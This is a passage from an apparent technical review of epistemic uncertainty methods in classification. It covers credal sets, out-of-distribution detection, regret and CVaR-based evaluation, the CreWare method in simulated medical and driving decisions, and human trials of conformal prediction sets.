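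However, the votes only approximate the true distribution. The mouse bone images have about 15 annotations each. If 80% of all possible annotators would choose a class, the share in a sample of 15 typically differs from 80% by about ten percentage points. A credal set that contained the true distribution could therefore easily miss the observed one. This means 3% is too low an estimate of real coverage, but sampling error probably doesn't explain all the misses.

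A credal set can thus be useful for ranking images even when it doesn't contain their true probabilities. Relative likelihood was among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet, yet its sets contained the annotators' distribution for only 8% of the drawn shapes. A doctor who uses lower and upper probabilities to choose a treatment needs the set to contain the true probabilities, and good detection scores are not evidence that it does.

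### Is unfamiliarity the same as ignorance?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using classifiers for OOD detection at all. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the familiar labels is correct, whereas OOD detection is about whether the input comes from the same source as the training data. For example, a classifier may be uncertain how to label an ambiguous lung scan even if it was trained on similar scans. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

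They extend the objection to methods that measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to do its task. In their test of such a network, a standard distance score separated pictures of dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. For ImageNet networks, even a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't fully separate the harder datasets. They treat the remaining errors as unavoidable for any method based on these features, although a more flexible classifier might remove some of them.

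In their view, ensembles and Bayesian networks don't solve the problem, because the epistemic uncertainty these models estimate is still about labels. Löhr and colleagues reply that CreWare's credal sets do respond to unfamiliar features, but this doesn't help when the features overlap, as those of the dogs and cats did.

The objection is strongest against using OOD detection to judge epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a scan from the new machine shows an unmistakable tumour. The source is unfamiliar, but a network could rightly predict the label with near certainty. A perfect epistemic score would be low for this scan, and the OOD test would count that as a failure.

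Hofman and colleagues accept that OOD detection only roughly indicates the quality of a credal set. They distinguish uncertainty about the class probabilities, which directly affects the choice of treatment, from a measure of how familiar an input is, which has no obvious role in that choice. A familiarity measure can still do well at OOD detection. In the *probly* results for CIFAR-10, a method that measures how densely the training examples cluster around an input scored 0.935 on far OOD images with a single network, slightly more than the deep ensemble.

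### Measuring the cost of ignorance

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) propose testing epistemic scores against regret, which is the extra expected loss from not knowing the true class probabilities. In the earlier treatment example, a doctor who goes by the ensemble's average treats the patient with scan B. If the true probability of disease is 0.9, treatment is the best choice and the regret is 0. If it is 0.1, treatment has an expected harm of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for doing nothing, so the regret is 0.5. The average regret across these two cases is 0.25, which equals the value of the specialist's advice. For scan A, the regret is 0 if the true probability is 0.5.

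They show that each test has a different ideal score, even for someone who knows all the true probabilities:

- For selective prediction, it is total uncertainty, because ambiguous cases cause errors too.
- For OOD detection, it is how much more common an input is in the unfamiliar source than in the familiar one.
- For active learning, it is how much a new label would reduce the retrained network's errors everywhere.
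- For the regret test, it is the regret at that input.

This matters for the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who ranked images by epistemic uncertainty in selective prediction. A correct epistemic score for scan A would be zero, so the classifier would keep scans like it and be wrong on about half of them. Mutual information may also be more useful than its detection scores suggest. For a Bayesian whose assumptions are right, it equals the expected regret under log loss, which is a good reason to use it even if another measure detects house numbers better.

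Paplhám and colleagues estimated the true probabilities from repeated human labels and tested fourteen methods. Some methods that ranked near the top on one test ranked near the bottom on another. On CIFAR-10, the ranking by regret had little in common with the rankings by OOD detection and active learning. Regret is closer to what a doctor needs, but measuring it requires many labels per scan, and those labels must reflect the disease and not just the radiologists' opinions.

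### One score for every kind of prediction

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, suggest converting every prediction to a credal set and giving it the score

$$\mathcal{E} = \min_{p \in Q} \big(-\log p_y\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{GH}(Q),$$

where $y$ is the true label, GH is the Hartley measure (here with natural logarithms) and lower scores are better. The first term is the log loss of the most favourable distribution in the set, and the second is a penalty for imprecision. A single distribution has no imprecision, so its score is the ordinary log loss.

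For scan B, the first term is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ whichever condition the patient has. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.555 and the total is 0.660. The averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.693, so the credal set has the better (lower) score. But it would also score better for scan A, where the hospital may know that the probability is 0.5. The score therefore rewards a forecaster for claiming more ignorance than they have. Singh and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is hard to avoid when scoring credal sets.

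The results also depend heavily on $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 1$, an ensemble of 15 networks scored 0.415 as a credal set and 0.195 as an average. The set would do better only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.43. Manchingal and colleagues recommend a low value when the user can abstain and a high one when a decision is unavoidable, as in a self-driving car. But a low value can be a poor measure of quality. In their experiments with $\lambda = 0.1$, an evidential network with 59% accuracy ranked above a Bayesian network with 89% accuracy, because the evidential network's credal sets were so wide that they nearly always included a distribution close to the right answer.

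## Do set-valued predictions improve decisions under distribution shift?

A classifier can be good at spotting unfamiliar scans without helping anyone choose a treatment. To test whether set-valued predictions improve decisions, researchers need test data that differ from the training data, a stated loss for every mistake, and a precise classifier that is just as cautious as the set-valued one. The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it, researchers can't tell whether an improvement comes from the set-valued predictions or from caution alone. For example, a hospital can avoid sending dying patients home without using a credal set if it admits every patient to intensive care.

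In 2026, Löhr and colleagues came close to meeting all three conditions for credal sets, which contain probability distributions. The experiments with human decision-makers described below used prediction sets, which contain labels.

### Judging a classifier by its worst losses

Löhr and colleagues judge decisions by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst losses. If $L^{(1)} \ge L^{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the losses of $N$ patients in decreasing order, the CVaR at level $\tau$ is

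$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i=1}^{\tau N} L^{(i)},$$

with $\tau N$ rounded up to a whole number. Suppose a classifier's decisions do no harm to 90 patients out of 100, 4 units of harm to eight, and 20 units to two. The average harm is 0.72, and the CVaR at 10% is $(8 \times 4 + 2 \times 20)/10 = 7.2$. If the two worst cases did 100 units of harm each, the CVaR would rise to 23.2. The value at risk that Kiyani and colleagues used would stay the same.

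CVaR is a property of the whole group, so a doctor can't minimise it one patient at a time. But it also equals

$$\min_v \Big\{ v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, L - v)\big] \Big\}.$$

Once someone has fixed the threshold $v$, the doctor can treat each patient separately and count only the harm above $v$. For a credal set $Q$, the rule is to choose the action

$$\arg\min_a \max_{q \in Q}\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max(0,\, L(a,Y) - v)\big],$$

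which is Gamma-maximin applied to the excess harm. Löhr and colleagues try many values of $v$ on held-out labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest CVaR.

This rule is cautious in two ways. Ignoring small losses makes it avoid severe outcomes, and taking the maximum over $Q$ protects against wrong probabilities. If $Q$ contains only one distribution, only the first kind of caution remains. A fair test needs this precise baseline because it is equally cautious about severe outcomes.

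### A credal set that widens far from the training data

CreWare, Löhr and colleagues' method for basing the width of a credal set on the amount of similar training data, works as follows:

1. Run all the training scans through one trained network and store their internal features.
2. Find the 200 training scans whose features are most similar to those of the new scan. Give each a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 if it is nearly identical and close to 0 if it is very different.
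3. Add up the weights for each class. The sums, $e_k$, play the role of patient counts.
4. Take $e_k$ divided by the total evidence $e$ as the best estimate of the class's probability.
5. Include every probability whose relative likelihood, given these counts, is at least $\alpha$.

If all the similar training scans are healthy, the earlier formula for the upper probability of disease becomes $1 - \alpha^{1/e}$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the value used in the main tests, this gives:

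| Total evidence | Best estimate of disease probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |

The intervals can be wide even at this strict level because the evidence can fall far below one patient.

To check the widths, Löhr and colleagues trained networks on BloodMNIST, a set of small blood cell images, and tested them on copies of the images with 11 kinds of distortion at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell sharply. The credal sets of earlier methods barely widened, while CreWare's widened a lot. The difference was even larger for images that weren't of blood cells. On breast ultrasounds, the credal wrapper had an AUROC of 0.025, meaning it gave blood cells higher uncertainty than ultrasounds about 97% of the time. CreWare's AUROC was 0.983.

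CreWare also trains only one network, so on CIFAR-10 its total training time was about a tenth of that of the ensemble methods.

### Which patients can go home?

The most direct test of decisions is a simulated emergency department with three conditions, three actions and these costs:

| | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

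If a patient is either healthy or septic, a doctor who minimises expected cost sends the patient home when the probability of sepsis is below 0.31. If only costs above a threshold of $v = 4$ count, this limit falls to 0.20.

Now suppose all the similar training patients were healthy, so the best estimate of the sepsis probability is 0. If the total evidence is 1, the upper probability is 0.05, and sending the patient home has a worst expected excess of $0.05 \times 16 = 0.8$, the lowest of the three options. If the evidence is 0.1, the upper probability is 0.40. The worst expected excess is then 6.4 for sending the patient home, 5.2 for flu treatment and 4 for intensive care, so the patient goes to intensive care. A rule that used only the best estimate would send the patient home in both cases.

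In the simulation, 3% of patients have sepsis with unusual symptoms. The training data include only about six of them instead of the expected 120, so nearly all the training patients with similar symptoms are healthy. The test data include these septic patients at the full 3%.

| | CVaR at 10% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, lowest expected cost | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| CreWare with the cautious rule | 6.7 | 1.97 |
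| Intensive care for everyone | 8.0 | 5.8 |

When Löhr and colleagues applied the same rule to the ordinary network's probabilities or to credal sets from an ensemble, it also reduced the worst losses, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the average loss. CreWare did better because it led to cautious decisions mainly for the patients who needed them.

This result has limits. With 30 unusual sepsis cases in the training data instead of six, the ordinary network's CVaR fell to 7.4, and the ensemble's credal sets did slightly better than CreWare's (6.36 against 6.49). The threshold also came from 2,000 labelled patients with the natural mix of conditions, which would include about 60 of the unusual sepsis cases. A hospital that had those 60 cases could add them to its training data. The 60 cases may also explain why the precise baseline admitted nearly everyone.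 It couldn't tell these patients from healthy ones, so it could protect them only by admitting both.

Whether CreWare's decisions are better overall depends on how much weight the worst cases deserve. Per 100 patients, it reduced the total loss for the worst ten from 102 units to 67 but raised it for the other ninety from 61 to 130. In the table, sending a septic patient home is already twenty times as bad as treating a flu patient correctly. A doctor who accepts those values and wants to minimize the total loss should prefer the ordinary network.

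### Reporting probabilities for distorted tissue images

Löhr and colleagues then tested the method on PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of tissue. The "decision" in this test is to report a probability distribution, which is scored by log loss, rather than to choose a treatment. They compared the method with alternatives including an ordinary network, two methods that concentrate training on the worst losses, and the credal wrapper with the same decision rule.

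CreWare's CVaR was lower than or equal to the others' at every distortion strength, for tails from the worst 1% to the worst 20%. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clean and lightly distorted images, and lower on heavily distorted ones.

The best evidence that the credal set itself helps comes from setting $\alpha$ to 1, which shrinks CreWare's set to its best estimate and changes nothing else. This precise version had the lowest average loss on clean images, but its CVaR was higher, and its losses grew faster as distortion increased.

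But almost any kind of hedging improves tail log loss. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 13.3 bits. A uniform forecast over the nine tissue types always has a loss of 3.2 bits, so its worst cases are no worse than its average. Löhr and colleagues included such a forecast for comparison and found that it did well on CVaR but badly on average. When they repeated the test with the Brier score, which can't exceed 2, increasing distortion produced a smaller gap between the methods. They didn't apply temperature scaling to the ordinary network's probabilities, so a higher temperature might have achieved some of the same improvement.

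The rule also produces a single distribution, which is deliberately distorted. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5 nats. The best report is 0.61 and 0.39. At 0.61, the loss for the likelier class reaches the threshold, so raising its probability further gains nothing and increases the loss if the other class is correct. The report would be the same if the likelier class had a true probability of 0.7 or 0.99. A doctor who mistook 0.61 for a calibrated probability could choose the wrong treatment.

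### A road where nobody has crashed yet

In the third test, a simulated car plans a route from past records. The short road takes 8 steps and crosses three dangerous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in one. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The score falls by 1 point for each step and by 8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and rises by 40 on arrival. The short road averages 20.4 points, and the detour always scores 14. The records contain between 1 and 50 observations of each dangerous square.

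A planner that maximised the average reward usually took the short road and crashed in 27% of drives. A second planner minimised CVaR using the observed crash frequencies. While the records contained no crashes, it estimated the risk as zero and took the short road too. A third planner used the same rule with credal sets. Its upper crash probability for a square was 0.85 after one observation without a crash, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. This planner always took the detour and never crashed.

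On a larger map with twelve dangerous squares in a row, each with a 1.2% crash probability, the second planner still took the shortcut after 67 observations of each square. It became safe only after 167 observations of each, while the credal planner was safe from the first.

The comparison between the second and third planners isolates the effect of the credal set, but the precise planner is unusually naive because it concludes from a single safe crossing that the risk is zero. With a flat prior, the crash probability after one safe crossing is 1/3 per square, and therefore 70% over three squares. After twenty safe crossings of each square, the total is still 13%. Either figure is enough for the CVaR rule to choose the detour, because the worst tenth of drives would all be crashes. A planner using a single distribution with a sensible prior would therefore also have avoided the road. Löhr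 and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses a second-order distribution for this purpose, but they did not test it.

The credal planner has a perfect safety record, but it scores 6.4 points less per drive on average than it would on the short road. If the three squares had been harmless, it would still have taken the detour until it had records of dozens of safe crossings, losing 18 points each time.

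### Sets of labels for noisy images

Tran and colleagues averaged 100 predictions from a Bayesian network, or from a network with dropout, and used utility-discounted accuracy to choose a set of labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, and photographs of plant leaves in 39 classes, using all four combinations of clean or very noisy training and test images.

They also changed the utility formula to give partial credit for near misses. A drone that confuses two apple diseases may still send the apple expert to the right farm, so a wrong label from the correct group scores 0.25. For one photograph of a cat, the network gave horse a probability of 0.39, ship 0.16 and cat 0.15. The usual formula produced the set {horse, ship}. Partial credit changed it to {horse, cat}, because the probability of other animals also counted in favour of cat.

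For networks trained on clean images, noise in the test images cut single-label accuracy by almost 60% on CIFAR-10 and the leaf images. Sets that averaged about two labels recovered some of the loss. The score Tran and colleagues report rose as they increased $c$, the reward for caution, but part of that rise is automatic because a higher $c$ raises the score of every correct set of two or more labels.

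Sets based on one distribution also fail when that distribution gives a wrong class high probability. For a noisy picture of another cat, a network trained on clean images gave frog a probability of 0.86 and cat 0.03, so the set contained only frog. A network trained on noisy images produced {cat, frog}. Training on noisy images generally made results almost the same for clean and noisy test images. Tran and colleagues conclude that their sets have limited benefits under strong shift and suggest trying sets of probabilities in such cases. Their results also suggest that training on noisy images is a simpler remedy if the hospital can predict the noise.

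Someone also has to choose $c$. Lopes de Souza and colleagues turned their idea of asking a doctor to compare two classifiers into a procedure that uses real examples. Each round uses a few cases on which the two classifiers would be equally good if $c$ were at the midpoint of its remaining range, so the doctor's answer halves that range. On six datasets, no round needed more than 12 examples, and five rounds together needed 32 to 42.

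The "doctor" in these tests was a program that had a fixed value of $c$ and never made a mistake. A real doctor might make one, and a single wrong answer would permanently exclude the correct value.

### Experiments with people

Prediction sets are supposed to help people decide, so they need to be tested with people. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most probable labels, and one saw a conformal prediction set. Cresswell and colleagues adjusted the sets to contain the correct label about as often as the three-label lists did.

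People were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets were shorter than the lists on average (1.7 to 2.5 labels), and they helped most when they contained only one label. A less efficient version, averaging 2.8 labels per set instead of 2.5, reduced accuracy in the emotion task to 56.9%. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

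In the emotion task, people given the model's prediction sets did worse than they would have by always accepting its first choice, which was right about 67% of the time. The same was true for names, but not for photographs. Participants saw no probabilities, so we don't know whether a calibrated distribution would have helped them more. The test data came from the same source as the calibration data, so the trial did not test decisions under distribution shift.

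Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested shifted data in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from a thousand classes. Twelve of the 16 were severely distorted, for example by blur, frost or snow. The participants received either no advice, the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set.

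On distorted images that the model found easy, the top label worked best. People were right 89.6% of the time with it, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the set. The results for hard distorted images were more favourable to sets:

| Accuracy on hard distorted images | No advice | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (about 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
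| Larger sets (about 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People were almost twice as accurate with the smaller sets as with no advice. The larger sets didn't improve their accuracy, but showing them the top label or the top ten labels reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be best to withhold predictions for such images.

The sets' one large advantage was that they contained the correct label for 90% of the images in both rows of the table, while the top ten contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. The sets kept their coverage because the model's probabilities spread over more labels when the images were distorted, which made the sets larger. The conformal guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift, and a model that stayed confident on distorted images would have produced small sets that missed the correct label. The experiment therefore shows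 how useful prediction sets can be when they keep their coverage under shift, but not how often they do.

### From volunteers to doctors

Both experiments recruited members of the public. Doctors have information about a patient that the model doesn't, and a prediction set may be a poor way to combine that information with the model's output. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to healthy, 0.35 to viral infection and 0.10 to bacterial infection, and the patient has a symptom that is three times as common in viral infections as in the other cases. To work out that the symptom raises the chance of a viral infection to 62%, the doctor needs the probabilities, not just the set {healthy, viral}.

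*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it was still unclear how prediction sets affect human decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) proposes future work including randomised trials with radiologists.

Some medical studies measure what prediction sets contain and infer that the sets would improve decisions. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when a cancer classifier's first choice was wrong, the prediction set contained the correct label 79.7% of the time. It argues that this would prompt doctors to order further tests. But a larger set is more likely to contain the correct label, and a list of the most probable classes would also have included many of these labels. In one of the paper's examples, the set contained three breast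 cancer categories, one of which was "indeterminate".

Extra labels can also mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with several experts' labels for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often added unlikely ones.

A more useful guarantee for a doctor would limit severe mistakes in treatment. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds prediction sets and actions to provide this guarantee and tests whether the data support it. It could certify an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 and skin-lesion images, but could not certify a limit of 1% in any of its three settings because there were too few severe cases. Even if a classifier makes no severe mistakes, a hospital needs 299 severe cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. For a limit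 of 5%, it needs 59. Testing several claims at once requires more cases, and after a change of scanner the hospital would have to start collecting them again.

### Would it be enough to abstain?

A precise classifier could also protect patients by abstaining and referring difficult cases to a specialist. None of the baselines that Löhr and colleagues tested could do this, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for their method.

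Abstaining when confidence is low wouldn't have been enough in the simulated emergency department, because the ordinary network was often confident that the unusual septic patients were healthy. Classifiers of cloudy satellite images were similarly confident in their mistakes. But the hospital could refer every patient for whom CreWare's total evidence, $e$, is low, without constructing a credal set.

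A credal set can make such referrals more selective. Suppose two patients each have total evidence of 0.1, and the choice for each is between being sent home and intensive care. All the first patient's evidence points to healthy, so the probability of sepsis is between 0 and 0.40. This range includes the cutoff of 0.31, so a specialist's opinion could change the decision. All the second patient's evidence points to sepsis, so the range is 0.60 to 1, and intensive care has the lower expected loss throughout. Referring patients only when the range includes the cutoff would send just the first to the specialist, whereas referring everyone with low evidence would send both.

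However, CreWare calculates these ranges from its best estimate and the total evidence. A precise classifier that reported both numbers would let the hospital make the same referrals.
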